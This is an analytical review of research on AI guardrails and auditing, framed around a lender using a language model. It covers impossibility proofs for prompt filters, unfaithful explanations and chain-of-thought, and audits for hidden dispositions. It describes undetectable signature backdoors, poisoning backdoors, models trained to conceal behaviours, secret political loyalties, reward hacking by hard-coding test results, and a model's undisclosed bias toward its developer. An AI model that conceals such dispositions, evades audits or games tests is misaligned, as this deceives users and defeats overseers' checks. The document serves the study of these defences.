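Some wrappers rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, represent such a wrapper as a function D that turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x). A score f(x) measures how badly the model behaves when it receives x, and x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The wrapper is meant to have three properties:

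- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves usefulness, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper can have all three properties if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. They checked the proof by computer in Lean.

For example, suppose the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each scored by its position, and τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, because those points are safe. Since the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

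The prompt that gets past the filter in this proof scores exactly at the threshold, τ. If the model responds to prompts at that score with a refusal, nobody is harmed. To show that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions, mainly that the score rises steeply beyond the threshold.

Continuity is also a strong assumption. A wrapper that leaves every point below 0.5 unchanged and sends all the others to 0 is both useful and complete, but it jumps at 0.5. Any filter that blocks one prompt and passes a very similar one makes the same kind of jump. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover hard blocklists, output filters, human review or changes to the model's training, so it doesn't apply to filters that block prompts, such as Amazon's.

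Real prompts are strings of separate tokens with nothing in between, so the proof has to fill the gaps with a smooth surface through the scores of real prompts. Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no surface and shows that a useful and complete wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is a minor limitation, since a filter that replaces every bad prompt with one safe prompt does this by design.

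Their experiment suggests that jumps help. They mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid, according to how indirect each prompt was and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated that a wrapper that makes jumps would leave 55 cells unsafe if it could move a prompt by at most one step on the grid, and none if it could move a prompt by up to eight steps.

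### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. The paper argues for this by extending Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publicised the proof in June 2026. The paper counts approval procedures, cleaning of training data and training the model to refuse as guardrails, as well as filters.

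The proof concerns a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. It shows that for every checker there is a true statement T, related to the forbidden prompts, that the checker can never confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

Vassilev takes T to be "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many algorithms of length n or less, so T is true of some x. Suppose the checker could confirm T for some x. An algorithm could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found an x with a proof of T, and output that x. This algorithm needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for everything else, so for large n it is far shorter than n. But it would output an x that no algorithm that short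 can output. The checker therefore can't confirm T for any forbidden prompt.

This theorem is about how short a program can be, and a guardrail can block a prompt without that information. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and some facts about them have no proof that the checker can verify. A one-line program still blocks them all. The proof also searches through the forbidden prompts, which assumes a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, and an exact filter needs the same thing. So the theorem doesn't establish that some prompt gets past every set of guardrails.

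NIST recommends that organisations keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The long record of successful attacks on language models is enough on its own to justify this advice.

### Worst cases and averages

A proof that every guard makes a mistake somewhere is about the worst case. A company may care more about the average error, meaning how often the guard is wrong about the outputs it receives. The average error can be close to zero even if the guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, because the model may almost never produce those texts.

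Amer and colleagues show that a guard can make very few errors in ordinary use even when the policy it enforces is undecidable. For any small number δ, such as 0.001, some finite set of outputs has a total probability greater than 1 − δ in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability of less than δ.

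The difficulty is knowing which outputs in the set are permitted, because no single algorithm can sort every such set when the policy is undecidable. People can sometimes sort a set by hand. If the lender's agent nearly always picks one of 200 letters that a lawyer has approved, a guard that blocks any other letter will be safe and will rarely interfere. If the model writes letters freely, the set would be far too large to review.

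Averages over ordinary use are no protection against someone who is looking for the guard's mistakes. Suppose that attackers account for a share α of all uses, that they get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and that each success costs at least λ. Then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs $20,000, the lender should expect to lose at least $1 per use, even if the guard is almost never wrong about ordinary applicants. For the same reason, a low error rate on ordinary traffic does not address the theorem about slow puzzles and fast filters, because G′ produces prompts that an attacker designed.

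Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about an output's meaning or effect specify an acceptable error rate and the kind of use and attacker it applies to. Some laws, such as the EU's new ban on certain sexual images, already allow some error, so a filter can satisfy them without being exact.

### Does the model have to change?

Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that filters outside the model can't make it safe. This is an argument for training models differently only if a retrained model would escape the limit that applies to filters.

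When a request is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, an external filter has to pass or block it while the puzzle is still unsolved. The model solves the puzzle before acting on the request, so a model trained to refuse could evaluate the request at that point.

When a rule is undecidable, training the model often can't avoid the limits that external filters face. Amer and colleagues prove that a model that writes only safe programs must leave infinitely many safe programs unwritten, however it was trained. The developer, like the designer of a filter, must choose between letting some unsafe programs through and losing some safe ones.

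| Result | Where the limit comes from | Could a retrained model escape it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues: prompt filters | The filter has much less computing time than the model | Yes, by judging the request after opening it | A filter with as much time as the model, or one that reads the model's internal states |
| Ball and colleagues: prompt filters, with keys | The model holds a key that the filter lacks | Yes, if training leaves no key in it | Access to the weights, if someone can find the key there |
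| Ball and colleagues: output filters | No feasible program can recognise the harm | Not through training that only scores answers | A definition of harm that a program can apply |
| Amer and colleagues | No algorithm can apply the rule | No, for rules about what programs do | A stricter rule that is decidable |
| Bhatt and colleagues | The wrapper must rewrite prompts smoothly and leave safe ones alone | Yes, if no prompt scores above the threshold any more | A filter that blocks prompts |
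| Vassilev | Some facts about program length have no proof | No, but those facts don't stop a guardrail from working | Nothing needed |

Only the two results about prompt filters, in the table's first rows, show an advantage for the model that an ordinary wrapper can't match. Even in those cases, a bigger filter and deeper access are alternatives to retraining, and the lender can buy a bigger filter without the developer's help.

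The usual kinds of safety training may not remove harmful outputs completely either. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out that much of this training only shifts probability from bad outputs to good ones. If training multiplies an output's probability by a positive number, however small, the output remains possible. Dutt and colleagues also put filters around a range of current models and found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computing, then levelled off above zero. That experiment is weak evidence because they identified harmful outputs by keywords, which can miss real harm and flag harmless text, but the point about probabilities doesn't depend on it.

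## Can an outside tool explain one output faithfully?

An outside tool can often show that a model's explanation of a decision is wrong, but it can rarely find everything that led to the decision. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant and gives heavy debt as the reason. The explanation is plausible because the applicant does have heavy debt and a loan officer would find the reason sensible. It is faithful only if the debt led the model to refuse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that there is no true explanation to compare the model's version with.

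Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, in two ways that need only prompts and replies. Some change a factor in the input and see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. Others check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

Explaining one decision also differs from describing the model's average behaviour. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changing one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application indicated a minority religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model gave the debt-to-income ratio as its deciding reason for refusing one, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved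 the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped.

That is good evidence about the model but weak evidence about any one applicant. Each model answered each version of a file only once, so some decisions would have flipped by chance. The 3.7-point average also doesn't identify the applicants whose religion mattered.

### Rerunning one refusal

The lender could look for the reasons behind a refusal in three ways. The model's answer can include them. Its raw reasoning may reveal more, but the lender gets at most a summary of it. The lender can also ignore what the model writes about itself, change the file and run the model again.

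Take an applicant whose file shows heavy debt and a nine-month gap in employment. The lender runs the file 200 times as it stands. It then runs a version in which the previous job lasts nine months longer, which closes the gap, and another that keeps the gap but cuts the debt to the average for approved applicants. The results might look like this:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate | Change from the original |
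|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 90% | – |
| No employment gap | 110 | 55% | −35 points, give or take 8 |
| Average debt | 168 | 84% | −6 points, give or take 7 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

In this file, the employment gap clearly made refusal more likely, but the apparent effect of the debt could be due to chance. If debt was the only reason in the model's explanation, the lender has good grounds to withhold the letter.

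However, the applicant received only one of the model's possible answers, and the reruns don't show whether that refusal depended on the gap. In 100 runs, closing the gap cuts refusals from 90 to 55, so at least 35 of the 90 refusals would have become approvals. At most 45 would have, because the model approves the application in only 45 of 100 runs without the gap. The chance that this applicant would have been approved without the gap is therefore between 39% (35/90) and 50% (45/90). More reruns won't narrow that range unless the lender can make the model repeat the same random choices on both versions of the file.

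### Where reruns mislead

Parts of a prompt can act together to produce an output. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate odd behaviour in other models by editing prompts, usually running each edit 30 times. In one case Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", which weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed both, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

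Renaming only "max" cut the error rate from about 87% to 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to 7%. A tool that added up those two effects would attribute 150 percentage points of error to the names, when the error rate was only about 87%. The two names misled the model together, so no division of the effect between them is correct.

A tool can also miss factors that mattered, and this error is harder to notice. If an employment gap and a short credit history are each enough for a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so a tool that edits one factor at a time will wrongly indicate that neither mattered. Testing pairs would reveal the error, but a file with 20 factors has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes.

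Edits can also produce files that no real applicant would submit. If the lender closes the employment gap but leaves nine months without salary in the bank statements, the model may react to the contradiction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that one earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent breast cancer records. They instead compared real records that differed in at most two features. A lender could do the same with past applicants, if any are similar enough.

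Random variation is another limit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different answers and explanations, so one run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. With 30 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference between their rates can reach 25 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if it changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points.

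Arcuschin and colleagues found average effects of between 1.5 and 6 points in loan decisions. Measuring a 4-point effect on one file to within 2 points can take about 4,800 runs of each version. An effect that small would hardly be a principal reason for refusing one applicant, but the effect can be large for a few people even when the average is small.

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation costs $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating agent. A lender that refuses 10,000 applications a month would pay $10,000 to $20,000 a month to investigate every refusal at $1 to $2 each, and more if its own model is expensive to run. It could afford to investigate a sample, or every refusal that an applicant disputes.

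An investigation covers only the factors that a person or model chose to test. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their agent's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they trust the measured effect of each edit more than the agent's explanation of the behaviour. If the provider has changed the model since the refusal, the reruns no longer test the model that produced it.

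### Comparing mentions with influence

To judge explanations in bulk, researchers insert a factor into many inputs and record two things each time. Influence, I, is 1 if the insertion changed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation names the inserted factor and 0 if it doesn't. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between the two:

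Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M).

It is 1 if the explanations name exactly the factors that changed decisions, and about 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. Suppose the lender runs 100 such tests:

| | Explanation names the factor | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the decision | 30 | 20 |
| Factor didn't change the decision | 10 | 40 |

For two yes-or-no quantities, the correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatched ones, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

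(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41.

Many studies report only the share of influential factors that the model mentions, which here is 30 out of 50, or 60%. A model that named every factor in the file would score 100% on that measure, although its explanations would be useless. It would get no credit under Phi-CCT, because it would mention factors regardless of their influence.

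The same table shows how far the lender could rely on a single explanation. Factors listed in the model's explanations changed the decision in 30 of 40 cases (75%), while factors omitted from them still changed it in 20 of 60 (a third). A score of 0.41 is therefore far too low for the lender to send the model's reasons to applicants unchecked.

### What models write about their decisions

Early experiments planted hints in multiple-choice questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. By 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged 39%.

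*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this kind of test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. For each of the 10,276 switches, another model judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint.

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this difference. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints based on a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before.

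These percentages depend partly on the test. A second method, which mostly searched the reasoning for keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 result, and Young suggests this is partly because the hints were more explicit.

Another of Young's results matters more for a lender that can't read the raw reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is a crude test, but a gap that large suggests the stated reasons leave out much of what the reasoning contains.

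Reasoning also becomes less informative when a cue arrives indirectly. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. This was sometimes a plain summary and sometimes raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or through a tool.

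They then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded the decision to follow it. In all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the information came through a tool than when it came in a message, and it was also lower when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and messages by at most 7 points. The lender's agent gets most of its information from raw documents that it opens with tools, and the reasoning recorded the decision least often under those conditions.

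Another approach is to test whether the model uses its written steps at all. Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence of reasoning at a time and checks whether the answer changes. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the answer changed at most 15% of the time on each of the six tasks. Some other models depended on their steps far more. Removing a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time for OpenAI's older o4-mini on five of the six tasks, and 91% to 93% of the time for two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

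A step in the written reasoning may describe a real cause of the answer even if the model could have reached the same answer without it. In 98% of the review tests, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer from a single sentence of its reasoning, which suggests that the sentences repeated one another. The experiment is good evidence against treating written reasoning as a record of necessary steps, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons are false.

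The most favourable evidence comes from tests of prediction. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short records about patients, employees and other people, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer to a similar record, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

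(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decided. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

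Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit when models explained odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. One reason may be that a record with a few fields contains fewer possible causes of an output than a long free-text prompt does. A loan application usually contains both fields and free text, so the lender can't assume that either result applies to its files.

Asking the model for a what-if explanation doesn't solve the problem. According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), when leading models were asked for a change that would flip their decision, they nearly always named one that worked, but these changes revealed little about where the decision boundary lay. "You would have been approved with ten times the income" may be true, but it doesn't help an applicant who needed 5% more. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the decision, the models typically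 named one that was too small.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, by comparing what influenced their answers with what their explanations mentioned. They inserted either a random word or somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into multiple-choice questions. They balanced the data so that half the insertions had changed the model's answer. The model then wrote 16 explanations for each question. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write explanations like those that scored above the average of the 16.

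The table gives Phi-CCT scores on questions kept out of training. The last column covers two datasets not used in training at all.

| Insertion and model | Before training | Trained on this kind of insertion | Trained on the other kind | Trained on this kind, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Random words, Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
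| Random words, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The gains were large for the kind of insertion used in training, but there was mostly no gain for the other kind. The exception is a small gain of 0.18 for Llama, which was from words to opinions according to the paper's text but from opinions to words according to its results table. Skill with opinions carried over to new datasets well for Qwen and partly for Llama, while skill with random words barely carried over.

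Cheah and colleagues used supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers, to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For opinions, the correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from about −0.05 to 0.59. But when asked to explain a decision, the models still failed to name the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the insertion hadn't affected the decision.

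The reinforcement-learning result also has weaknesses. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential before training began, and those labels may have become outdated as training changed the models. Some of the gain could come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models became worse at answering the questions.

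The scoring is also lenient. In one example, the inserted word "tutorially" appeared in an answer option. The trained Llama received full reward for an explanation that repeated the option while dismissing it, even though the explanation didn't indicate that the word had changed the answer.

A model can disclose an influence on its answer and still be swayed by it. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a newer training method, includes a number puzzle in which a hint led every version of the model to switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The version trained with CRoS wrote that it was matching the provided answer, but its answer was still wrong. Similarly, a lender's model that openly marked people down for their religion would be explaining its decisions faithfully but still discriminating illegally.

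Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for building this kind of training into model development generally. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, and an unfaithful explanation can look perfectly good on its own. "Refused because of heavy debt" only looks wrong beside the same model's refusal of the same applicant without the debt. They propose scoring related answers together and maximising

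L + λ × E[φ].

L is the usual training objective. The consistency score φ is 0 if a group of answers fits together and −1 if it doesn't. E[φ] is the average score, and λ is the weight given to consistency. For written reasoning, the developer would change the factors described as decisive in the reasoning, run the model again, and check whether the new answer fits.

A model could score well on consistency by writing explanations so cautious that nothing contradicts them. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also say that consistency training may make models more rigid, and cite experiments in which it amplified sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour, which would make it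 harder to score well with vague explanations.

A deeper objection is that a model trained on a test may learn only to pass that test. The weak transfer between words and opinions supports this. Karvonen and colleagues also cite other researchers whose training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) suggested checking for this problem by training a model on one type of explanation and seeing whether other types improve.

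Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check. They trained two models on tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both improved on new prompts and on planted hints, which the training hadn't included. Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at judging whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, and the smaller model's didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predicting models but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

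Researchers also disagree about whether a model has information about its own decisions that an outsider couldn't learn. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model to predict a second, using the same data the second had received about itself, and it did so as well as the second model did. If this result holds more widely, an outside predictor trained on enough reruns could replace the model's account of itself. But Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. If that is generally true, training the model could use information that a wrapper lacks.

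### Checking an explanation and producing one

A wrapper is enough to check an explanation that names a specific factor with a large effect. The lender can remove the factor, rerun the file and withhold the letter if the refusal rate hardly changes. It should then test combinations of factors before concluding that this one was irrelevant. The lender also needs the provider to maintain access to the model version that made the decision.

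Producing a faithful explanation is harder. A wrapper can draft one from its own test results, and "closing the gap cut the refusal rate from 90% to 55%" would be a true statement about the model, but the wrapper can't guarantee that the explanation lists every reason. To get a model that reliably names its own reasons, the developer has to change the training, and the methods tested so far haven't produced explanations that a lender could send out unchecked. Even with better training, the lender would need reruns to check whether the explanations were faithful on its own loan files.

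The lender could instead avoid asking the model for the decision. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and running the program produces the answer, so the explanation is the calculation itself. Similarly, the lender could use its model to extract income, debts and employment dates from the file, then make the decision with an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard would supply the accurate principal reasons that Regulation B requires, and an employee could check each extracted fact against the documents. The lender would lose whatever the model's broader judgement had added, but it wouldn't need the developer's help.

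## Can outside testing rule out a hidden disposition?

Outside testing can find some hidden dispositions, but it can't show that a model has none. If a lender uses a model to assess loan applications and an applicant disputes a refusal, the lender has the file and can run it again. But a hidden disposition may depend on a kind of file that the lender hasn't received yet and wouldn't think to invent. The model's developer has more evidence than the lender, but not enough to rule out a hidden disposition either.

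A model might approve any application that contains a certain odd phrase. It might have a concealed loyalty and steer borrowers towards one insurer whenever they ask for advice. Or it might treat applicants fairly only when the prompt looks like a test.

Such a tendency can arise without anyone planting it. Qureshi describes an example from the work of Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, Claude's developer. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect, and Claude didn't disclose the bias. Anyone with text access could make this comparison, but only if they thought to try it.

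A bad answer that recurs under the same condition is enough to show that a model has a disposition to misbehave. To rule out such a disposition, testers would have to cover every condition under which the model might misbehave, because a test that finds no misbehavior is evidence only about the conditions it covered.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the lender draws 3,000 applications at random from its real traffic, runs them through the model and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such applications, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lender can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance 5%:

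(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. That is a useful fact about ordinary applications, but it says very little about rare conditions.

| How often the condition occurs | Chance that it appears in 3,000 tests | Expected occurrences in 10 million applications | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
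| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 10 | 3 million |

A condition that occurs in one of every million loan applications will almost certainly be missing from the tests, but it will occur about ten times in ten million applications. Even three million tests would be enough only if the model misbehaved every time the condition occurred and somebody noticed. Noticing is difficult because an unfair refusal looks much like a fair one until the lender compares it with a similar application.

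The 0.1% limit also applies only to applications like the ones tested. If the lender starts offering mortgages, it has to test again. And someone who knows the trigger can send it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

Deliberately chosen tests can work far better than random ones. If the lender suspects that a certain phrase sways the model, it can rerun files with and without the phrase. But the lender has to know what to suspect, and an attacker can make that practically impossible.

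### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier is accurate on the bank's test data, but the firm has built in a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The firm could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them, for instance, how to change the last few digits of the loan amount.

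One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it with a matching public key. In simplified form, the classifier checks whether some minor digits of each application are a valid signature on the rest. If they are, it gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

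If the bank's queries turned up an application on which the classifier's output differed from an honestly trained classifier's, that application would have to contain a valid signature. The bank would then have forged a signature without the key, which cryptographers believe is impossible with any feasible amount of computing. So the bank can't expect to find even one such application, however it picks its tests. Seeing a few doctored applications wouldn't help it make a new one either.

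This construction can put a backdoor in any classifier, but the proof covers only auditors who are limited to sending queries. An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. This stronger proof doesn't extend to large language models.

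Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it could have a backdoor. They show that the signature version can survive a little extra training. They suggest checking the training process instead. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, and the firm could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed computation. That works if the firm contributes only computing power, but the bank has a harder problem if it also relies on the firm to design the training.

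A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker is an outsider who can only add bad examples to an honest developer's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors for which all the information about the trigger enters training through the labels on the poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't use a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

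Kaneko also tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no set-up produced a backdoor that both worked and stayed hidden from this kind of defender. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a lender that has never seen the backdoor in action does not have.

### How often auditors find what is there

These proofs are about dispositions hidden as well as possible, and real ones may be much easier to find. To measure how much easier, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *AuditBench*. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess.

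An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many openings, which the target then continued as raw text, outside the usual user-assistant format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best text-based ones. With one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty, success fell to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

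This is good evidence that access to a model's internals is not enough to settle whether it has a hidden disposition. Internal evidence did sometimes help. When one model was biased against the regulation of AI, the agent discovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in plain English. But with two of the text-based tools, it discovered the bias in 15 of 16 runs each.

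In other cases the agent had the evidence but didn't use it well. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, and a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features found some related to the format of programming problems. Even with this evidence, the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between finding evidence and using it to narrow as agents improve.

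For the lender, 58.0% is probably too optimistic. The tool that achieved it needs a service that continues raw text, and the 35.5% for chat is closer to what a customer of a hosted model can achieve. Success rates also varied widely around the average. When the researchers taught a behaviour through example conversations and trained against confession with the tougher of two methods, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The behaviours were also narrow and deliberately planted, which may make them easier to find than tendencies that develop gradually during training.

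Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so the results don't directly show what a clean audit is worth. That depends on how likely a disposition was beforehand. Suppose the lender puts the chance at 10%, and buys an audit that would detect a disposition 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one anyway is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

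If the audit detects only 22.2% of dispositions, the chance falls from 10% to just 8%.

The result of an automated audit can also depend heavily on its set-up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating on programming tasks using Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another. A panel of models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Across the pairings, most of the increase appeared when the auditor received only a summary of the benchmark. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A lender that bought only one of these audits could have formed quite a different view of the same model depending on which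 one it bought.

### Loyalty to one person

A concealed loyalty is especially hard to find if the auditor doesn't know whom the model favours. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of test conversations. The rate was at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

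The researchers then ran audits with fixed lists of prompts, giving the auditor more information at each stage. The auditor detected nothing when told only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still detected nothing when also told what kind of conversation triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

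Each 0% comes from only 30 responses, so the true rate could be nearly 10%. But a rate that high is unlikely, because all five techniques scored zero on every model until the auditor had the name. Petri's audits couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones at these stages either.

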